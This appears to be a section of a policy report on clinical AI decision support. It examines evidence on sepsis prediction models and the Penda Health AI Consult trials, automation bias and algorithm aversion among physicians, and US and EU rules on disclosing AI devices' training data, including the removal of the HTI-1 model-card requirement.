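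A related study in 2022 examined 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports that mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95 per cent confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, after adjustment for differences between patients. This was a relative reduction of 18.7 per cent.

Clinicians in this comparison were not randomly assigned to respond early or late. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* points out that a late response may be a sign that the team was small or overwhelmed. An overwhelmed team may give worse care in other ways. Clinicians may also confirm sepsis faster when the symptoms are typical and the treatment is obvious. The researchers adjusted for many such differences but could not adjust for those they had not measured.

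The comparison also concerns the speed of the response rather than the value of TREWS, because the software had flagged every patient in it. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a single-centre trial in Thailand in which researchers randomised groups of patients to another AI sepsis alert or to usual care. With the alert, 68 per cent of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60 per cent without it.

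Henry and colleagues also interviewed 20 physicians and nurses who used TREWS at a 285-bed community hospital. All of them preferred it to the hospital's previous sepsis alert, which was based on a simple rule and kept reappearing for patients whose diagnosis was already clear. The developers had designed TREWS to alert only after a sign of organ dysfunction, so clinicians usually had something to verify. Clinicians had also been able to question the developers and ask for changes.

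The clinicians barely distinguished machine learning from ordinary rules. Most could not explain how TREWS differed from the old alert, and some wrongly thought TREWS checked whether measurements had crossed set thresholds. They did not expect understanding its logic better to change their decisions. One emergency physician said that the system "can't help you with what it can't see", and clinicians checked the alert by examining the patient.

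Another emergency physician did want to know which population the model came from, and whether it "looks like the patients that I'm treating". This was a condition for trusting the system in general, and the physician didn't describe checking it for each alert. The study can't show how common that interest is, because it included only 20 interviews at a hospital where the system was popular.

#### The current Epic model

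Epic released a second version of its model in 2022. By August 2025, organisations representing 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. They set the threshold at each site to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases. The table gives their results for the second version.

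| Health system | Visits with sepsis (%) | Threshold score (0–100) | Positive predictive value (%) | Median warning before clinicians recognised sepsis (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1 | 14 | 13 | 7.1 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4 | 29 | 26 | 3.4 |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5 | 37 | 25 | 1.4 |
| MetroHealth | 1.8 | 35 | 20 | 3.2 |

The second version outperformed the first at every site. At the same sensitivity, its positive predictive value was 13 to 26 per cent, compared with 7 to 14 per cent for the first version. Most patients the second version flagged still did not develop sepsis, so most overrides of its alerts could be correct.

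The 60 per cent sensitivity also excludes patients who developed sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet, whom the researchers left out on Epic's recommendation. At Michigan this removed 30 per cent of sepsis cases, so the model would have caught about 42 per cent of the original total. A clinician reassured by the absence of an alert would be over-relying on the model.

### AI Consult in Kenya

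Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its clinicians are mostly clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. Penda's software, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o language model to check their notes, test orders, diagnoses and prescriptions. A green tick means no concern, and a yellow bell marks advice that the clinician can choose to open. A red alert interrupts the clinician, who must acknowledge it but can then leave the decision unchanged.

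*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 visits between January and April 2025. Penda had randomly assigned about half of the clinicians at each clinic to use the tool. For the others, the software recorded the alerts it would have shown. The researchers counted a visit as "left in red" if the software's last check of any part of the visit produced a red warning.

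At first, 35 to 40 per cent of visits in both groups ended with a red alert still in place, so showing clinicians the warnings had made almost no difference. Penda's reviewers found that the red alerts were generally sound, which suggests clinicians were relying on them too little.

Some of the causes were practical. The software slowed down when many clinicians used it, so the engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, when it was too late to act on a warning. Penda coached them to write notes during the visit and had respected colleagues at each clinic promote the tool. It also told clinicians how often they ended visits with an alert still red and how they ranked against their peers.

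The share of visits left in red then fell to 20 per cent among clinicians with the tool, while it stayed at 40 per cent among those without it. Penda made these changes at about the same time, so the study cannot show which mattered most. The clinicians with the highest rates improved at first, but their rates rose again towards the end.

Independent physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had AI Consult. After the coaching began, clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without it. In the first month the reductions had been 6 and 4 per cent, small enough to be due to chance. This is consistent with the tool helping only once clinicians started responding to it.

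The size of the benefit is uncertain for several reasons. Two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error (kappa of 0.22 to 0.29). They rated visits from the written record, so fuller notes could have made a clinician's care look better. Fuller notes could also have lowered the left-in-red rate, because clinicians could sometimes clear a warning by adding a missing detail. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

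The software was not always right either. Physicians found treatment errors in 68 per cent of visits where the last treatment check was red and in 34 per cent of those where it was green. A clinician who took the green tick as approval would have missed the errors in the second group.

#### A randomised trial with patient outcomes

A trial designed to measure patient outcomes followed almost immediately. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or being harmed by a missed diagnosis.

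Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 per cent) in the AI Consult group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0 per cent) in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with AI Consult, but the confidence interval ran from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. The trial had enough patients to detect a halving of treatment failures but not a small benefit. Reviewers rated the recorded diagnoses and treatment plans more highly in the AI Consult group.

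The control group may also have benefited from the tool. The trial began four days after Penda's earlier rollout of AI Consult ended, and some control clinicians may have used the tool then. Korom and colleagues had found that clinicians with the tool learned to avoid red warnings. The share of their visits in which the first check was red fell from 45 to 35 per cent.

The most useful evidence about clinicians' behaviour is an expert panel's review of 1,000 red alerts. The panel rated 918 mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 42 unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the clinician's decision about the advice unjustified in 716 cases.

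Outright rejection cannot explain most of these unjustified decisions. Even if the panel had faulted all 232 rejections and all 195 cases of full compliance, the other 289 would still have come from clinicians who followed part of the advice. A clinician might, for example, stop an unsuitable antibiotic but not order the test that the software also recommended. This would look like a success in a log that recorded only whether the clinician changed something.

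The trial added no incentives or enforcement to encourage clinicians to use AI Consult. Its results are therefore a reasonable guide to ordinary use, but a poor guide to what the tool could achieve with the coaching Penda had used earlier.

#### Unused advice in experiments

Experiments with written cases also suggest that physicians leave good advice unused. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomised 50 US physicians to use either GPT-4 and conventional resources or conventional resources alone. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median diagnostic score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

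Later trials have been more favourable. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2025 trial in which physicians with GPT-4 made better decisions about patients' care but took longer. In a 2026 trial, AI opinions improved diagnosis whether they came before or after the physician's own. Physicians working with the model did not clearly outperform the model alone in either trial.

Part of the explanation may be algorithm aversion, a tendency to distrust advice from an algorithm even after learning that it is more accurate. Medical Economics reports that roughly 75 per cent of studies on the subject have found it, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts. Written cases also make the model look better than it would in practice, because someone has already collected and organised the relevant facts. A physician with a real patient has to decide what to ask and what to examine, and may have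 good reasons to discount advice based on an incomplete history.

### Following wrong advice

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists saw a grade with each mammogram that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten grades were correct, but the researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

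Radiologists at every level of experience did far worse when the suggested grade was wrong. Accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists, from 81 to 25 per cent among moderately experienced ones and from 82 to 46 per cent among the very experienced. The inexperienced group was the most easily swayed by suggestions that overstated how suspicious a mammogram was, an error that can lead to unnecessary tests.

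These falls overstate the harm from wrong advice because they compare it with correct advice rather than with no advice. If correct suggestions raised the radiologists' scores, part of each fall is the loss of that help. The experiment may also differ from ordinary practice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) points out that the AI system was simulated. Its first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, and they were not warned that it would then be wrong 30 per cent of the time.

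In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI markings. Some of the markings pointed to aneurysms that were not there. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without these false markings, but only seven of 30 with them. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings in both conditions. Experience seems to protect against automation bias, but nine readers are too few to show how much.

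#### Wrong advice from language models

Physicians can follow wrong advice from a language model even when they are free to ignore it and have learned about its weaknesses. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), by Qazi and colleagues, describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. One group received unaltered advice, and the other received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases.

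The group given unaltered advice scored an average of 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and the group given advice with errors scored 73.3 per cent. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the groups did equally well on the other three, the difference on the cases with errors would have been about 28 points.

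NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 per cent of participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT. Like the mammography experiment, the trial measures the difference between good and bad advice. It had no group without AI advice, so it does not show whether physicians would have done better without ChatGPT. That depends on how often a real model is wrong, and the trial's error rate of one case in two was artificial.

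A 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested whether a warning about doubtful advice would help. It gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a coloured reliability rating derived from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw the advice alone (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

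The physicians received both a general accuracy figure and a rating for the case in front of them, so the trial cannot separate the effects of the two. The ratings also depended on other models detecting the mistake. If all the models made the same mistake, a green rating could make the wrong advice more persuasive.

Clinicians may not notice that they are relying on bad advice. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026), clinicians diagnosed 62.5 per cent of cases correctly when an AI tool suggested the right diagnosis and 40.0 per cent when it suggested the wrong one. Their confidence tended to be higher when the tool was on, but it did not vary with whether the tool was right.

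### What differs from rule-based alerts

These studies do not compare the same warning from a rule and from a model, so they cannot isolate the effect of the AI itself. TREWS and AI Consult also had more support from their developers than most drug alerts get. But some problems are more common with AI alerts than with rule-based ones.

#### The reason for the warning is harder to check

A physician who sees a warning about morphine and diazepam can check it in seconds. A sepsis score is harder to check because it combines many measurements, and often no single one explains it. Clinicians using TREWS dealt with this by examining the patient, but that works only once the patient shows visible signs of sepsis. Earlier predictions are therefore harder to confirm, although they give clinicians more time to act.

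A language model's explanations and citations do not necessarily make its advice easier to judge. Chanda and colleagues asked physicians whether CORA's citations supported its answer. When CORA was right, physicians who had been wrong adopted its answer 77 per cent of the time if they thought a citation supported it and 34 per cent if they did not. When CORA was wrong, physicians who had been right gave up their answer in 15 of 23 cases where they thought a citation supported CORA's answer and in two of 25 where they did not.

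The researchers did not assign the citations at random, and physicians who already found an answer convincing may have been more inclined to see support for it. But in those 15 cases, the physicians looked at the evidence and reached the wrong answer. Visual explanations may be no better. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium*, they did not eliminate the harm from biased AI advice.

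#### Accuracy varies from one hospital to another

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that outside evaluations of Epic's first sepsis model found areas under the curve from 0.47 to 0.83. The area under the curve is the probability that the model scores a patient with sepsis higher than one without, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

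The second version still varied between the four health systems, although each had tuned it on its own past patients. In the evaluation by Wong, Currey and colleagues, an alert in Oregon was twice as likely to be correct as one in Michigan. A score of 30 would have triggered an alert at those two sites but not at Emory or MetroHealth. A nurse who moved from one system to another could not safely assume that the model was as reliable there.

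Rule-based alerts also differ between hospitals, as the Boston hospital found when it changed systems and lost its local adjustments. But staff can read a rule and see which condition is causing the false alarms. To check a predictive model, they have to compare its scores with the outcomes of many patients, and an individual clinician rarely sees enough cases to do this.

#### The same clinicians can under-rely and over-rely

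Chanda and colleagues found both algorithm aversion and automation bias in the same group of physicians using the same tool. Newer clinicians may be more prone to automation bias, but very experienced radiologists also lost nearly half their accuracy when the suggested grade was wrong.

This makes it risky to urge clinicians just to trust AI more or to trust it less. If the dermatology physicians had adopted CORA's answer in all 219 cases where either the physician or CORA was right and the other was wrong, they would have gained 61 correct answers and lost 31. If they had ignored CORA in all of those cases, they would have kept the 17 correct answers they gave up but lost the 110 they gained. Following CORA more often would have helped because it was right in 171 of the 219 cases. At a hospital where a tool was usually wrong when its answer differed from the physicians', following it more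 often would do more harm than good.

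## What must AI device labels say about training data, and what do they say?

US rules require manufacturers to describe an AI-enabled device's purpose and risks, and sometimes how it performed in testing, but they rarely require a description of its training data. The main exception, a rule for predictive tools in electronic health records, ends on 28 December 2026. The European Union (EU) will require some information about training data, but it has postponed this requirement for medical devices until August 2028. Audits suggest that manufacturers disclose little when they don't have to.

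### Labelling of regulated devices

The general US labelling rule for prescription devices, which predates modern AI, does not mention training data. Under the rule, labelling must give practitioners the information they need to use the device safely, including its indications, hazards, contraindications and precautions.

FDA has set more specific conditions for some kinds of AI device, including software that moves suspicious scans up the radiologist's worklist, like the tool that did not flag the woman with the broken wrist. The labelling for this software must describe the intended patients, the compatible scanners and the situations in which the software may fail. It must also summarise the performance testing, including the characteristics of the test data and results broken down by factors such as disease stage and imaging equipment. These conditions are binding, but they require manufacturers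 to describe only the test data, not the training data.

Test results are often more useful to a clinician than a description of the training data. If a tool has found 190 of 200 bleeds in patients under 40, it matters little that few of the training patients were that young. The training data matter more when the test was too small to estimate the detection rate precisely. A tool that found all ten bleeds among the young patients in its test could still have a true detection rate as low as 69 per cent, the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval. A physician might then want to know whether the tool was trained on many young patients or hardly any. The description can also show that the training and test scans came from the same hospitals, which makes a good test result weak evidence of how the tool would perform elsewhere.

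FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices would fill part of this gap. Its appendices include a sample model card, and its "Disease X" example gives results by age group alongside the make-up of the training set, so a reader can compare the two. Neither the draft nor final FDA guidance is binding, and manufacturers may meet the legal requirements in another way.

### Decision support that clinicians can check for themselves

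Some decision-support software needs no device labelling because US law does not treat it as a device. Congress created this exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Software qualifies if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests and monitoring equipment.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
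3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software.

The morphine warning meets all four conditions because the physician can easily check it. The tool that checks scans for bleeding fails the first, so it is a device no matter how well its manufacturer explains it.

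The fourth condition is harder to meet for a model that turns dozens of measurements into a score. In the 2022 version of its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, FDA recommended that developers describe in plain language how the algorithm works, what data it relies on and how well it performed in validation. The description of the data should include details such as patients' sex, ethnicity and disease and the collection sites, so that professionals can judge whether the data represent their own patients.

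A developer can therefore keep software outside device regulation partly by describing the data behind it. The legal argument that the software needs no FDA review rests partly on clinicians being able to compare a patient with that description. The software must make this comparison possible, but the developer does not have to show that clinicians make it.

FDA revised this guidance in January 2026. It kept the condition about independent review but relaxed its position on software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options. Under the 2022 version, such software was generally a device. FDA now does not intend to enforce device requirements for such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. More software can therefore reach clinicians with their review as the main check.

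### The EU's instructions for use

The EU's AI Act treats an AI-enabled medical device as "high-risk" if an independent body has to assess it before sale, as with most diagnostic software. The manufacturer of a high-risk system must supply instructions for use that cover its intended purpose, accuracy and the foreseeable circumstances in which it could cause harm. "When appropriate", the instructions must also report performance for particular groups of people and give relevant information about the training, validation and testing data.

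Those two words let manufacturers decide how much to disclose. One manufacturer might list the hospitals, scanners and age groups that the training data came from, while another might include only a sentence about the required image format. Regulators will get more detail than users, because the technical documentation that manufacturers keep for them must describe where the training data came from and how it was selected, labelled and cleaned.

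The Act addresses the instructions to "deployers", the organisations or people who use a system under their own authority. In a hospital, the deployer is usually the hospital itself, which must follow the instructions and assign competent people to oversee the system. The manufacturer must design the system so that those people can understand its limits and remain aware of automation bias. The Act therefore implies that someone will read the instructions, though not necessarily the physician treating the patient.

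The EU AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use, such as software for triaging emergency patients, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. For now, EU device law requires instructions to cover matters such as purpose, target patients, performance and remaining risks, but it does not specifically require them to describe training data.

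### The US model-card rule

The most detailed US requirement came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), rather than from FDA. ONC runs a certification programme for health-record software. Participation is voluntary, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in Medicare's interoperability programmes, so few large developers could decline. ONC could therefore use certification to set requirements for predictive tools that FDA does not review.

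ONC released its HTI-1 rule on 13 December 2023, according to *HHS ONC Issues Final Rule Health Data Technology and Interoperability*, a notice from the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC). The rule took effect on 8 February 2024, and ONC (2024) listed better "algorithm transparency" among its aims. From the start of 2025, developers of certified software had to give users 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supplied, such as one that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis.

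Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on the rule's removal, summarises the attributes. They included who built the tool and who paid for it, its intended use and population, and its known risks and limits. They also covered the data it learned from, how the developer validated it, how well it performed, and the plans for maintaining and monitoring it. People commonly called the set a model card. Users had to be able to record and change the information so that a hospital could, for instance, add the results of its own tests.

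Such a card could have helped a hospital choose a sepsis model. If its validation entry had shown that Epic used billing codes to define sepsis, for example, the hospital would have had a reason to test the model on its own patients before turning on the alert.

HTI-1 also required developers to manage the risks of the predictive tools they supplied. A developer had to provide the information for tools it supplied as part of its certified product, but an outside company that sold a hospital a separate tool had no duty to fill in a card.

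ONC expected the information to affect purchasing as well as individual decisions. It reasoned that health organisations would choose more accurate tools if they could compare them. For sepsis alone, it estimated that greater use of more sensitive models would save up to $3 billion over ten years.

### The proposal to remove it

On 29 December 2025, less than a year after the cards became available, the same office, by then called ASTP/ONC after a reorganisation, proposed abolishing them. Its proposed rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), known as HTI-5, would remove both the source attributes and the risk-management duty.

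Part of the reason was political. When ASTP/ONC adopted HTI-1, it cited two of President Biden's executive orders, one on racial equity and one on AI. President Trump revoked both in January 2025 and ordered agencies to review actions taken under the AI order. ASTP/ONC acknowledged that it had first proposed the transparency requirements more than six months before the AI order was issued, but considered their objectives closely aligned with it.

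The office also argued that the cards had not worked. Developers had told it that most clinical users lacked the time or technical background to engage with the cards. It knew of no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed an attribute. It also had not found evidence that the requirement had led anyone to remove a deficient algorithm or test one on local data. It concluded that its earlier assumption about the value of the information was wrong and that the predicted benefits had not appeared.

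The conclusion is stronger than this evidence supports. The claim about clinicians' time came from a letter by the EHR Association, whose members sell health-record software and bear the cost of the cards. HTI-1 did not require hospitals to publish how often staff opened a card, so the lack of public evidence does not indicate how often they did. The $3 billion estimate also covered ten years and depended on hospitals choosing different tools. A hospital that bought a sepsis model in 2023 would have had little reason to replace it by the end of 2025.

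Still, a government that imposes a cost should eventually be able to show some benefit, and ASTP/ONC could not. If it had collected usage data from a sample of hospitals, it could have found out whether nobody wanted the card or whether a few purchasing staff consulted it once and found it decisive.

The developers' complaint about unequal treatment was stronger. They called it "simply unacceptable" that certified software had to meet rigorous requirements when many other technology companies selling health AI did not. ASTP/ONC agreed that the treatment was inconsistent but said it lacked the authority to treat similar technologies alike. The office could end the inconsistency by removing the duty it had created, but it could not extend that duty to everyone on its own.

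Developers also said the requirements were expensive and held back innovation. Some of the expense came from a related part of the rule, which required certified software to support predictive tools that used any item in a national list of standard health data. The list includes telephone numbers and their types, which few medical models need. ASTP/ONC also proposed shortening this list of inputs. Making only that change would have cut costs and kept the cards.

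### Objections

According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of the public comments on the issue opposed removing the cards, and some argued that the cards were read mainly by hospital committees, not bedside clinicians. One of the most detailed objections came from the California Department of Justice (2026), which had been investigating hospitals' use of commercial algorithms since August 2022.

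Many of the hospitals the department questioned relied on the vendor's assurance that a tool was ethical and unbiased. They generally knew little about how vendors had built their models, and reported that important information was "often shrouded behind proprietary walls". Some had removed race from the data but did not report assessing whether this affected bias. Providers said they needed understandable and comprehensive information from vendors.

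These findings are good evidence that hospitals lacked information, but they are less useful for judging whether the cards supplied it. The inquiry began more than two years before the first cards appeared, and the department did not report how many hospitals had since used a card to reject or restrict a tool.

The department also cited a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems, technology companies and others. About 90 per cent of more than 150 respondents, who included technology companies and academics as well as providers, rated AI transparency as important. The survey measured what people valued, which may differ from what they read. The coalition later introduced its own voluntary model cards in 36 health systems. This is stronger evidence of demand because the health systems had to put some effort into adopting the cards.

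The department saw clinicians' difficulty with the cards as a reason to improve them. It cited a developer that had settled with the Texas attorney general's office over false claims it made to providers about its products. A card that repeats such claims could do harm by making them look official, so a duty to disclose needs some check on accuracy. The department also argued that an executive order does not excuse an agency from justifying a change in its rules.

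One of its examples shows what a description of training data can miss. In 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues reported on an algorithm that US hospitals and insurers used to select patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted patients' healthcare costs and used them as a measure of medical need. Black patients tended to have lower costs than equally sick white patients because they had less access to care, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. The patients in the training data might have looked representative. To spot the problem, a reader would have needed to know that the algorithm predicted costs and to realise that costs were a poor measure of illness.

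### The final rule

ONC, by then using its old name again, released the final version of HTI-5 on 26 October 2026. In *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC described its aims as reducing the burden on developers and promoting innovation. It had proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, but *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that it removed 14 and revised seven. The office therefore scaled back many of its proposals, but not the one on model cards.

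Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that developers no longer have to supply or display the source attributes, manage the risks of their predictive tools as a condition of certification, or regularly review both. The rule keeps the criterion for decision support, so certified software must still be able to provide it.

The government published the rule on 28 October 2026. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress by the government's audit office, gives the rule's effective date as 28 December 2026, except for three amendments that take effect on 1 January 2027. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* had scheduled the decision-support changes for the main effective date, and Nonalgorithmic also gives 28 December as the date the model-card requirement ends. The requirement will have lasted just under two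 years.

ONC's final reasons included claims that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care and that algorithm safety was a matter for FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in healthcare. The EHR Association (2026) said it was pleased that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations but was still evaluating the rule.

HHS estimates that HTI-5 as a whole will save $1.55 billion. This is the present value of saving $108.1 million a year indefinitely from 2027, discounted at 7 per cent a year. The estimate combines all the removed and revised criteria, so it cannot be compared with the expected benefits of the model cards alone.

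Leaving algorithm safety to other agencies works only if they cover the same tools. Nonalgorithmic points out that many of the predictive tools in health records fall outside FDA's device review. The remaining federal safeguard for those tools is the discrimination rule, which requires hospitals and other healthcare organisations to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use characteristics such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination. From 28 December, these organisations will have no federal right to a model card that could help them do this. The rule also does not address many ordinary failures, such as a model that works badly with a different brand of scanner.

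HTI-5 does not forbid developers from continuing to publish the cards they have already written. But each card describes one version of a model. If a developer retrains the model in 2027 and leaves the old card in place, a hospital could compare its patients with the training data for an outdated version.

### What manufacturers disclose

Most audits of disclosure rely on summaries that FDA publishes when it authorises a device. AI-enabled devices mostly reach the US market through 510(k) clearance, in which the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The public summary is separate from the labelling, which includes instructions for use that may contain more information. These audits may therefore understate what a hospital that buys the device can learn.

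Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, examined 903 devices and found reports of a clinical performance study for 505 (56 per cent). Of those studies, 29 per cent gave sex-specific data and 23 per cent addressed age groups.

Including devices without a reported clinical study lowers the proportions. Sex-specific data were available for only 145 of the 903 devices (16 per cent) and age-specific data for 117 (13 per cent). For the other devices, a physician treating a 34-year-old woman could not have learned from the summary whether the software works as well for women or for younger adults. These figures concern evaluation, not training, but if a manufacturer has not published how a device performs in young patients, the make-up of the training set is one of the few remaining clues to its performance in that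 group.

Information about training is also scarce. Lin, Jain and colleagues reviewed 691 devices in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (*JAMA Health Forum*, 2025). The devices' summaries omitted the training sample size for 53 per cent, the study design for 47 per cent and demographic information for 96 per cent. Fewer than 1 per cent reported patient outcomes.

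Both studies found demographic information missing for a large majority of devices. They give different impressions of how often it is missing, probably because they covered different sets of devices and counted different things. Some summaries might give only the average age, while others report results for men and women separately, which is more informative. Researchers have to decide whether either is enough.

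*Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) scored public summaries for 1,012 devices on 17 items about the model, its data and its performance. The average score was 3.3. Fewer than one summary in ten identified the source of the training data, which a clinician would need to know to judge whether the model had learned from hospitals like their own. Scores rose by about 0.9 points after 2021, when FDA and the British and Canadian regulators published voluntary principles for good machine-learning practice, but most items still went unreported.

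Disclosure in Europe seems similar. Fehr, Citro and colleagues (2024), in *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, scored the public documentation of 14 AI products for radiology that were certified for sale there. Scores ranged from 6 to 61 per cent of the available points, with a median of 29 per cent, though 14 products are too few for a precise estimate.

An older study examined documents written for customers, which are closer to labelling. *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models From a Single Vendor* (Lu, Callahan and colleagues, 2022) checked Epic's documentation for 12 of its models, including the sepsis model, against 220 items drawn from 15 published guidelines on reporting predictive models. The median document supplied 39 per cent of the applicable items.

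That figure makes the documents look worse than a comparison with any one guideline would, because no single guideline includes all 220 items. Many of the guidelines were also written for researchers publishing papers, whose readers differ from a software company's. The study predates HTI-1, so it describes what a large vendor chose to tell customers before it had to provide the 31 attributes. It also shows that the experts who write such guidelines disagree about what to include, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to know when it has disclosed enough.

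### Why manufacturers disclose little

The simplest reason for leaving out training data is that the rules seldom require it. The regulation on 510(k) summaries requires a description of the device, its intended use and the tests that support equivalence, but does not mention training data. FDA reviewers may see far more in the confidential part of an application, so a fact missing from the public summary does not mean that the manufacturer failed to record it or that FDA failed to consider it.

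Manufacturers also regard their data as a trade secret. Assembling and labelling hundreds of thousands of scans is expensive, and a competitor could benefit from knowing which hospitals supplied them or how specialists labelled them. Contracts with those hospitals may also restrict disclosure. These reasons justify withholding some details, but not all of them. A competitor could not rebuild an AI model just by knowing that a tenth of its training patients were under 40 or that the scans came from two models of scanner.

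Disclosure can also invite criticism and lose sales. Suppose two companies sell similar tools for detecting bleeding, both trained mostly on older patients from university hospitals, but only the first company discloses this. A journalist, a competitor or a lawyer can then point to a weakness in the first tool, and a community hospital may choose the second, which is equally limited, because it sees no flaw in it.

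A duty on both companies would remove this disadvantage, because buyers could compare the tools and would notice a blank entry. HTI-1 imposed such a duty only on developers of certified health records, so they complained about competitors outside the programme. Their complaint supports extending the rule to those competitors as much as it supports having no rule.

Some manufacturers may be unable to provide the information. Hospitals often strip personal details from scans before sharing them, and a company that bought such a collection may not know the patients' ethnicity or even their exact ages. Mitchell and colleagues anticipated such gaps when they proposed model cards in 2018. A label can still state that the information is unknown, which would at least keep readers from assuming the manufacturer had checked.

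## Do clinicians read labels?

Clinicians probably seldom read AI labels while treating patients, but there is very little direct evidence. The most direct is a claim by US officials that clinicians rarely opened model cards, apparently made without a count to support it. Surveys and public comments are weaker evidence because they show what people say they want from a label, not what they read. Studies of drug warnings measure behaviour, but not in response to AI labels, and a prescriber who overrides a warning may still have read it.

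### The claim that clinicians rarely opened model cards

According to Nonalgorithmic, ASTP/ONC said that clinicians rarely opened model cards and gave this as a reason for ending the model-card requirement. Ten months earlier, the agency had said only that it knew of no public evidence that anyone used the cards. It would have needed a count of how often clinicians opened the cards to know that they rarely did.

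The proposal's only source on clinicians' habits is the EHR Association's letter of 16 April 2025, which says that clinicians lack time and technical background. The first cards had come into use at the start of that year, so the association's developers had at most 15 weeks of experience with them. The letter also covered decision support based on ordinary written rules. It gives a plausible reason why clinicians might not read a card, but no figure for how many did.

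Older software could have provided some evidence on whether clinicians read labels. In 2012 the certification rules began to require decision-support software to display the source of its advice, such as a bibliographic citation. Clinicians had had this information for about 12 years when the model cards arrived, but ASTP/ONC cited no data on whether they looked at it.

The office gave no figure for the model cards, though it did give figures for some other requirements it wanted to drop. For example, only 54 of 707 certified products were certified for a function that records care plans. That figure counts the products that offer the function, not the people who use it.

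Health-record software vendors may be able to collect better evidence. Oracle's *Provide Feedback on a DSI Model Card* describes a questionnaire that users can fill in about a card, including when a notification about a patient appears. The answers go to the user's technical support team, so there may be evidence about the cards that ONC never saw. Questionnaires would still miss users who read a card but had no comment. Neither vendors nor hospitals seem to have published logs of how often users open the cards.

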